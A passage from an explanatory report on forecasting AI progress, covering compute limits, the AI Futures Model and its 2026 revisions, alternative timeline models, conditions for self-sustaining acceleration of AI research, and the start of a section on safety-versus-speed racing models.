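| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithms depend on compute | Algorithms improve regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 9 months |
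| None | No steady growth | 15 months |

If a government froze compute to slow AI, progress would nearly stop in the left column's case and slow by half in the right column's. The data from 2026 are evidence against strict proportionality, so the left column probably overstates the effect. The right column probably understates it, because researchers need some experiments and some algorithms pay off only at large scale.

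A limit's scope matters as much as its strictness. A cap on the size of training runs would still let laboratories expand their experiments, so algorithms could keep improving and the result would look like the right column even if experiments were essential. Laboratories might also move chips from training to experiments, which would speed up algorithmic progress for a time. A limit has to cover all R&D compute to slow both the growth of training runs and algorithmic progress.

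Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reaches a similar conclusion from the Anthropic data. METR attributed about 80 percent of the company's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers give a company reason to buy more R&D compute, and that AI's share falls below half once this growth in compute is counted. In his formula, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so halving R&D compute would immediately cut that pace by 27 percent.

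Even if experiment compute stopped growing entirely, algorithmic progress would slow only gradually under Jones's law. With a return to research of 0.95 and efficiency initially growing 3.5-fold a year, the pace would halve in about nine months if λ is 1, or about two years if λ is 0.39, as in the Stockfish data. During that time the horizon would continue to grow, and milestones that were already close would arrive with little delay.

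## Simulating the whole process: the AI Futures Model

The forecast for slower compute growth needed only one equation because compute was its only input to research. If AI systems also do research, each new model changes how quickly the next one arrives. Usually no simple formula gives the result, so modellers run a simulation. They start with today's compute, staff and algorithms, calculate a short period of progress, update every quantity, and repeat until the simulated AI reaches a stated milestone. Because many of the numbers are uncertain, they run the simulation many times with different values and report how often the milestone falls on each date.

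The *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI development to forecast when AI will automate coding, when it will automate the rest of AI research, and how fast AI will improve after that. It was built by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI.

### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, presents the main forerunner of the AI Futures Model. Epoch AI programmed Davidson's model and put a version online that readers can adjust, which it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

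One of the main parameters in Davidson's model is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every task, which he based on comparisons with the human brain. Another is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and one that can do them all. If that gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows at a steady 12-fold a year, AI crosses it in 3.7 years. The simulation gives a shorter time because an AI that can do 20 percent of tasks already speeds up research on algorithms and chips, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more tasks.

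With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. According to the AI Futures Project, updating those inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds investment and the wider economy. In GATE, AI automates work, which raises economic output, and the model calculates how much of that output is invested in chips and other capital. Expanding capacity quickly costs extra, which limits how fast investment can increase compute. With its median settings, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034. The AI Futures Model leaves out the wider economy and the automation of chip design and production, and its developers use their own judgement to account for them.

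### How the AI Futures Model works

The model follows one leading AI company. The growth of the company's compute and human staff are inputs, and the company divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. Each step of the simulation has four parts:

- **Coding.** AI can do a growing share of coding tasks as effective compute rises, and human programmers move to the remaining tasks. The tasks are strong complements (σ is about 0.33), so the ones AI can't do hold back the total.
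- **Experiments.** Coding labour and experiment compute combine through the constant-elasticity formula, with a σ of about 0.87. Both have diminishing returns. The formula uses the square root of coding labour, and experiment compute raised to the power 0.65.
- **Research taste.** This is the modellers' term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. They assume that a researcher in the top 0.1 percent gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own.
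- **Algorithms.** Research effort (R) is taste multiplied by the output of experiments. Algorithmic efficiency (A) then grows at the rate R / A^β, which is Jones's law with the diminishing returns to labour and compute already included in R.

The new algorithms raise effective compute, which determines AI's coding ability and taste in the next step.

The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. To estimate how much effective compute this takes, the modellers worked out how METR's time horizon had risen with effective compute and extended that relationship to the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need.

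The second milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people. The last is superintelligence. At virtually every cognitive task, its lead over the best humans would be twice their lead over the median professional.

### One set of parameters from start to finish

Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, estimated in December 2025 that the time horizon was doubling about every 5.5 months. He thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of 125 years at 80 percent reliability.

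AI would speed up research long before reaching that point, but by much less than it would speed up coding. If AI can do 90 percent of coding tasks at negligible cost, programmers concentrate on the remaining tenth, and coding labour rises about 32-fold. Diminishing returns reduce this to an effective 5.6-fold increase. If coding labour and experiment compute have equal weights, experimental output rises only 2.2-fold, because the company has no more compute for experiments than before.

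This example assumes equal weights, which imply that even unlimited coding labour could speed up experiments only about 87-fold. The modellers' 90 percent interval for this limit runs from 2 to 201. If the limit were 10, the 2.2-fold increase would shrink to 1.6-fold.

With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for the Automated Coder is late 2030. From then on, extra coding labour helps less and less because experiment compute is scarce, so further acceleration depends mostly on research taste. At his median values, doubling algorithmic efficiency improves AI's taste by 19 percent. But it also uses up some of the easier ideas, so achieving the next doubling in the same time takes 24 percent more research effort. If only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last.

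The general formula for the ratio of one doubling time to the previous one is

2^(β/m − 1),

where m is the percentage improvement in taste from 1 percent more effective compute. Lifland's medians are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. If m were larger than β, the doublings would get faster and taste alone could produce self-sustaining acceleration. This happens in 38 percent of his simulations.

Growing compute also keeps progress going in the simulations without self-sustaining acceleration. Superintelligence arrives within a year of the Automated Coder in 26 percent of all Lifland's simulations and within three years in 43 percent. The median gap is about five years.

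Lifland then adjusted these results. He moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. His 80 percent interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. He also raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43 to 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production.

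### The assumed curve

The group had built an earlier model to accompany *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario about the near future by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were later. In a detailed 2025 critique, a pseudonymous blogger argued that an assumed curve largely determined the earlier model's results.

The curve was superexponential, meaning each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 55 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite by then, whether it starts at one hour or one second.

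A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It starts with an 80 percent horizon of half an hour in January 2026, counts 2,000 working hours in a year, and leaves out changes in compute growth and AI's help with research. The last two columns show when the horizon reaches the required length:

| Horizon needed | First doubling | Every doubling takes as long | Each takes 10 percent less time |
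|---|---|---|---|
| 125 years | 5.5 months | Late 2034 | Late 2029 |
| 3 years | 5.5 months | Early 2032 | Mid-2029 |
| 3 years | 4 months | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |
| 1 year | 4 months | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |

With the superexponential curve, requiring a horizon of 125 years instead of 3 adds only about six months. The assumed shape of the curve matters far more than the required horizon.

The modellers argue in defence that AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would then be infinite, which an ordinary exponential curve never reaches. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, a physicist replied that AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does only 10 years of it, so a longer horizon than that exceeds what any person could do. He compared this to chess programs, which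 are far better than any human but still have finite strength. Kokotajlo agreed that exponential trends are generally more common, but still thought a superexponential one suited the time horizon.

The modellers' argument gives some reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually. It doesn't show when the bend will start or how sharp it will be, and the forecast dates depend on both.

The new model kept the curve but changed much else. At median settings, it predicts a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in December 2031. The earlier model predicted January 2027 with a superexponential curve and September 2028 with an exponential one. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference between the two superexponential versions as follows:

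- About two years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation of coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns to research, which the developers hadn't realised, and also had a bug that exaggerated AI's help in the intermediate years.
- About one year comes from new estimates of parameters, mostly for the time horizon.
- About one year comes from slower projected growth in compute and staff.
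- About one year comes from including experiment compute, which the old model had ignored.

Most of the change therefore came from correcting the model, with only a small part due to new evidence about AI.

### A simpler alternative

The new model's results still depend heavily on the curve. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that changing the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built an alternative model with 8 parameters instead of 33 and no time horizon, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

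In Kwa's model, AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, and humans do the rest. Humans are always the bottleneck, so automation multiplies their labour by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles labour, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that never reaches 100 percent. Kwa assumed that f was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026, and that going from 50 to 73 percent would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

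The median simulation reached 99 percent automation in 2032. Kwa made several assumptions that delay this date, such as ruling out full automation and treating research taste as part of the same work as coding. He also made one change that brings it forward, setting the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute to 1, slightly above the AI Futures Model's value.

The result shows that a forecast for the early 2030s doesn't require a superexponential time horizon. It isn't independent confirmation, though, because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took many of his values from similar models. He called these values "basically educated guesses" and spent about 15 hours on the project. He also didn't think testing the model on past data was feasible, because AI did little of the research before 2025.

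### How the forecasts changed in 2026

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), they moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Kokotajlo (2026) attributed the revision to four changes to the model. The group switched to METR's larger task collection and added results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from 3 years to 1, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

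The shorter doubling time probably mattered most. With the superexponential curve in the table above, changing only the doubling time brings the date forward by about 11 months, compared with about 2 months for changing only the required horizon.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. It gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple version of this method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

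This method is less sensitive to the choice of endpoint. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The starting point matters more, since a starting uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the Automated Coder by about a year.

The evidence on current uplift is poor. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought they were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Surveys of Anthropic employees suggested a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure was a median among the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the second was a geometric mean. The modellers expect employees to overestimate uplift, but argue that the trend is still informative unless this bias has grown.

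The other new method used revenue. A leading AI company's annualised revenue had risen about 10-fold for every 15 ECI points. Lifland and colleagues extended this relationship to the revenue they would expect a company with an Automated Coder to earn. They acknowledged that revenue depends on things besides capability, such as how much compute the company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for each method. They tried to set the parameters without looking at the results, but admitted they might have favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland did look at results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

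The August update hardly changed the forecast dates, but it clarified that they would now be based on AI progressing as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. The modellers also began to simulate the training run needed before a company can use a new algorithm, which lowered the forecast probability of very fast progress after the Automated Coder.

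On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. It followed METR's study of Anthropic, which found that progress there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't easily check that conclusion.

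In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the dates should move closer, but he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, lower than the AI Futures Project did. He also thought that people who changed their minds because of the METR report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. Naam disagrees more fundamentally, arguing that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real research than these forecasts imply. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can score.

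### Which parts come from data

The simulation combines measurements with guesses, and its developers say that only some parameters have an empirical basis:

| Part of the model | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Current growth of the time horizon | METR's measurements, with some judgement about which period to use |
| Current coding uplift | One METR study, employee surveys and private estimates |
| Future compute and staff | Projections |
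| Horizon or uplift needed for an Automated Coder | Judgement |
| How much easier each doubling of the horizon gets | Judgement, supported by a theoretical argument |
| Spread of taste among human researchers | Judgement, checked against a survey with 12 responses |
| How fast AI's taste improves | How quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures |

The predicted date of the Automated Coder therefore has some support from data, but it also depends on a judgement about the endpoint. The pace afterwards depends mostly on research taste, which researchers had barely measured when the group built the model. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the model less for this period. He thought disagreements about how to model it mattered more than evidence about individual parameters. By August, early results from a forthcoming test of research taste had led Lifland to raise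 two of his taste estimates slightly.

The final forecasts also include adjustments made outside the model. Lifland, for example, adds a year and a half to the time before the Automated Coder. The unadjusted dates are the ones the equations imply.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project also checks how closely events have followed *AI 2027*. In early 2026, it estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In August, it raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, and it would arrive in early 2028 at 60 percent.

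The two grades aren't strictly comparable, because the August assessment dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and compute. The modellers thought the scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 was accurate. They had also expected Chinese AI to be about six months behind the leading American models, close to the seven months they later estimated from the ECI. The scenario described China merging its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but the modellers found no sign of this. They also overestimated how important the public would consider AI, at least by the survey they had chosen.

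The scenario was further off on AI's contribution to research than the average pace suggests. One critic noted that the group's first assessment put this uplift at only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted, while benchmarks and data centres were much closer to their predicted levels. The modellers say part of the gap arose because they overestimated uplift at the scenario's starting point. This error matters most for the simulation because AI's help with research drives the acceleration it forecasts.

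## Testing whether AI research can accelerate itself

The AI Futures Model uses dozens of parameters to simulate how AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether progress could keep speeding up if human staff and compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and reduce the question to three numbers.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. An explosion also requires that the machines get better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Researchers use up the easier ideas as they go, so even a fully automated laboratory could make slower and slower progress.

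### The condition

Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each of these links has an elasticity:

- **Capability's response to algorithms (u)** is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent.
- **Research effort's response to capability (v)** is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1 percent.
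- **The return to research (λ/β)** is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort.

The condition follows from Jones's law, in which the growth rate of A is θ × R^λ / A^β. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent while staff and compute stay fixed. Capability rises by u percent and research effort by u × v percent, so the top of the fraction rises by λ × u × v percent. The bottom rises by β percent, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth speeds up if the top rises by more than the bottom, which means

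(λ/β) × v × u > 1.

With Stockfish's β of 0.48, each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 28 percent if AI adds nothing to research. Each doubling slows progress by 15 percent if the product of the three numbers is 0.5, and speeds it up by 18 percent if the product is 1.5. A product of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth.

AI can speed up research a lot without meeting the condition. If staff and compute keep growing steadily, a product of 0.5 eventually makes algorithms improve at least twice as fast as they would without AI's help. But this faster progress would fade if staff and compute stopped growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and adds that AI development could cross it before anyone sees an acceleration.

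### What the available numbers imply

Cunningham and colleagues put rough values into the condition. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They set capability's response to algorithms at 6.5, the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of training compute. With these values, the product exceeds 1 if research effort's response to capability is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

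Capability is defined as e^ECI, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 percent more productive.

The estimate of the actual response starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported a 4-fold uplift in a company survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or 0.087 (about 9 percent). The estimated response is therefore 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

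By these figures, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but the uplift and the ECI score come from different models. The survey appeared in the system card (the safety and capability report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues publish only this one calculation, but the same formula gives very different thresholds with other plausible inputs. The table keeps research effort growing 3-fold a year and varies the other two:

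| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Slope of ECI against compute | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Is 9 percent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.5 | 15 percent | No |
| 3-fold | 4.5 | 22 percent | No |
| 10-fold | 6.5 | 7 percent | Yes |
| 10-fold | 4.5 | 11 percent | No |

The 10-fold rate is Ho's estimate for all stages of training. Using it reverses the conclusion if the slope is 6.5, but not if the slope is 4.5, which is in the middle of the range from Meta's Llama models. If the uplift is 2-fold instead of 4-fold, the gain is only about 4 percent per point, which is too low in every row.

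The return to research in the third row may also be too high, because the row combines a recent, high estimate of algorithmic progress with the older figure for research effort. If laboratories' research effort had also grown 10-fold a year, the return would be 1 again and the threshold would go back to 15 percent.

If compute is fixed, the 6.5 slope probably also overstates the effect of algorithms that help mainly in large training runs, so each ECI point would have to add more research effort.

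However, the 9 percent gain per point is an average over more than a year, and AI has been getting more useful in research. Suppose the uplift was only 1.6-fold after the first 10 of the 16 points and rose to 4-fold over the last 6. The recent gain would then be about 15 percent per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

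### Why the staff survey overstates research effort

The survey asked staff how much AI speeds up their own work, but research also needs compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has a weight of one third and an elasticity of substitution of 1 with compute, a 4-fold rise in labour multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Research effort then rises by 3 percent per ECI point instead of 9 percent.

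Staff may also report their speed on the tasks where they use AI most. If engineers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding 4 times as fast, the same work takes 62.5 percent as long, so they get 1.6 times as much done. Because labour has a weight of one third, total research effort rises by only 17 percent, or about 1 percent per ECI point.

A different method also gives a low estimate of how strongly research effort responds to capability. If a laboratory minimises its costs, this response equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by γ, the exponent that trades capability for inference compute. To reach 15 percent per point, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI if γ is 0.3, the top estimate, and the entire budget if γ is 0.15, the bottom estimate.

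OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders don't know what the share is, but it must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent.

### Narrow capabilities and growth spurts

AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help improve algorithms "narrow capabilities" and those that produce value in the wider economy "broad capabilities". The feedback condition involves only narrow capabilities.

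Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the next doubling arrive 10 percent faster, but adds 20 percent less to broad capabilities than the doubling before. Algorithmic progress then accelerates, while the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by 12 percent with each doubling, because 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

This could happen if AI learns fastest on tasks that a computer can check automatically, such as coding, mathematics and making a training run faster. AI might improve much more slowly at vague or messy tasks, for lack of suitable training data. Models did poorly when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which is an early sign of such a gap even within AI research. The gap could also close suddenly if an AI that only optimises algorithms found one that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with other tasks too.

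An acceleration could also stop because AI improves only some parts of the training process. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on one process and half on another, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55 percent, a 1.8-fold gain. Making it 100 times as efficient gives a 1.98-fold gain, and the gain can never exceed 2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

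Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the programs that do a model's arithmetic already use 50 percent of a chip's maximum speed, researchers can at most double the programs' efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much more.

METR tested current AI on a task of this kind, speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The agents' curve came from a single run, so the exact point where progress stalled is uncertain. This fits what Cunningham and a co-author call an apple-picking model, in which agents quickly find the easy improvements and gain little from searching longer.

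### Revenue that buys more compute

The analysis so far has held compute fixed, but a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this revenue loop to the research loop. More revenue pays for larger training runs, more data, more experiments and more AI researchers, which all lead to better models. Progress can sustain itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

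The loop from revenue to training compute may be strong for a single company. On the 6.5 slope, ten times the training compute goes with about 15 more ECI points. A leading company's revenue has risen about 10-fold for every 15 points, according to an estimate used in the AI Futures Project's August forecast. If the company spends a constant share of its revenue on training compute, ten times the compute leads to ten times the revenue, which pays for ten times the compute. This loop alone then has a strength of about 1, and the research loop adds another 0.56.

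This calculation almost certainly gives too high a figure. Revenue also grew because customers gradually adopted AI and companies obtained more chips to serve them. With a slope of 4.5, the loop's strength falls to about 0.7. One company can buy many more chips without raising chip prices much, but the whole industry can't. Laboratories also mostly spend investors' money, so their budgets depend on expected revenue as well as current revenue.

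For the economy as a whole, the loop has been much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8 percent over the next three. Local opposition can also stop companies from turning money into compute. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

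*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these loops across the economy. In the model, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In a simulation where AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

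This result assumes that AI has already fully automated software research, but it does suggest that a little automation elsewhere can matter, because better chips and more money remove some of the limits on software. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

### Cheaper AI labour and smarter AI labour

A laboratory can increase its AI labour by making its AI models smarter or cheaper to run. In many models of AI research, these are interchangeable, so running more copies can make up for weaker AI models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

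Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that complement each other. Smarter AI can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient AI does more work per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can already do. He shows that self-sustaining acceleration requires both intelligence and efficiency to improve fast enough.

If AI gets cheaper but can't do more tasks, the tasks that still need people limit research output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61 and half of the tasks are automated, unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about 6-fold. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold.

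If AI gets smarter but nothing else changes, it has to spread the same compute over more tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough compute to run AI equal to another 1,000. The laboratory's research output can never exceed that of 2,000 researchers, however many tasks the AI learns to do.

Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of improvement, and both returns have to be above 1 for AI research to accelerate itself. For compute efficiency, he divides the growth in work per unit of compute by the growth in research staff. Work per unit of compute grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

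For smarter AI, he combines METR's time horizon with data on how long research tasks take people. He assumes a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He counts only the 46 percent of the horizon's growth that came from better software, because he holds compute fixed. At that pace, the limit that human tasks set on research rises about 20-fold a year, which gives a return of 3.45.

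The inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them. He warns that this share is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and much of that evidence is weak. Cheaper AI had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a more robust result. How fast AI gets cheaper to run accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

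The baseline estimate of 1.07 is fragile. Tadepalli measures research effort by staff alone, although labs' compute also grew. If research effort tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return would be about 0.84 and the condition would fail. His model also leaves out compute for experiments, which could slow research even if AI labour were plentiful.

The estimate for smarter AI rests on METR's tasks, which are tidier than most research, so 3.45 may be too high as well. The model could also err in the other direction, because it can't represent an AI with much better research taste than any human. It treats an AI that does a task brilliantly the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost.

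Cunningham and colleagues reach a different conclusion in an appendix that treats cheaper inference as a separate loop. The strengths of the two loops add together, so cheaper AI could push progress past the threshold even if smarter AI alone fell short. This holds when extra AI labour always helps at least a little, but with Tadepalli's human-only tasks, it eventually stops helping. The NanoGPT experiment fits Tadepalli's account better, since agents gained little from extra spending once they had found the easy improvements.

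Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers what happens once AI can do all research tasks as well as people. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If research depends only on that number, v × u equals 1 and the condition becomes that the return to research exceeds 1. This is why so much of the earlier debate was about whether it does.

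Ord calls the result a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. That argument holds only after full automation, because more copies of the same AI can't produce a labour explosion while some tasks still need people.

### How long each round of improvement takes

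The equations so far assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately, but a laboratory has to find the improvement, train a new model and start using it. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it affects how an acceleration ends.

Suppose each new generation of AI is 20 percent better than the last, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If generation time has no lower limit, capability becomes infinite after five years, for the same reason that the superexponential time horizon does.

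If no generation can take less than a month, the laboratory reaches that limit after about four years. From then on, capability grows exponentially, at a constant rate of about 9-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold at the start.

Ord thinks it is more likely that growth will speed up as AI takes over research and generations get shorter, continue at a fast exponential rate once generations can't get any shorter, and slow as AI approaches some limit on its abilities. He stresses that AI could be dangerous without any explosion, because a constant 10-fold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

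Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is therefore a poor guide to how far an acceleration would go. It applies only to current conditions, and all three elasticities can change. According to Ord, a value above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 is evidence against, but neither is conclusive. He suggests that regulators could require laboratories to report their generation times.

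His analysis also applies to the AI Futures Project's argument that the time horizon will become infinite. An infinite time horizon would only require the AI to stop making mistakes on the kind of task METR uses. The AI could still be worse than people at learning new skills or at tasks that the benchmark doesn't include.

### Measures of AI's contribution to research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes better visibility into the automation of AI research its first priority. At present, most of the evidence comes from the laboratories themselves:

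| Measure | Who measured it and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift among Anthropic staff | Anthropic, by survey | About 4-fold |
| Uplift among technical workers | METR, by survey | 1.4- to 2-fold |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic, by counting lines | About 8-fold growth from 2024 to spring 2026 |
| Quality of research decisions | Anthropic, by comparing Claude's choices with its researchers' | Claude did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 models |
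| Share of research compute used to run coding AI | OpenAI, from internal records | 100-fold growth in six months |
| Share of research that Claude leads | Anthropic, by using its own models to rate 378 types of work, weighted by staff time | 26 percent in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February |

These measures all show AI doing more, but none shows how much research effort increases per ECI point. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines of code doesn't necessarily produce eight times as much useful research. OpenAI's figure measures how much it spends on AI labour, not what that labour achieves. Anthropic's ratings come closest to the share of tasks in Tadepalli's model, but he couldn't use them because Anthropic published only the totals.

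Benchmark results are also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. The same models usually fail at complex debugging, which is also a large part of research.

If AI had greatly sped up research, capability should also be rising faster. At the usual growth rates of compute and algorithms, the 6.5 slope implies a gain of about 16 ECI points a year. If algorithms improved twice as fast, the gain would be about 23 points. In Epoch AI's data, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which shows no sign of acceleration.

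The ECI covers only released models, though, and a two-year trend would barely reflect a change in the last few months. METR's autumn study of Anthropic found that progress inside the company was about twice as fast as in earlier years. But a speedup of that size doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the product is only 0.56, yet AI's help would eventually make algorithms improve at least 2.3 times as fast as they would without it.

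A controlled trial could measure the missing elasticity. A laboratory could randomly assign some teams its newest model and others a model that scores five ECI points lower, and give all teams equal staff and compute. If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, the teams with the newest model should have about twice as much research effort as the others. If each point adds 9 percent, they should have about 1.5 times as much.

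## Safety and performance competing for the same compute

A developer that uses chips for safety work has fewer left to improve performance, so a less careful rival may overtake it. The models described so far leave out this tradeoff. Other researchers treat it as a race in which each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed.

### A race between teams

In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability that it can't change, and it chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is

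score = capability − safety,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

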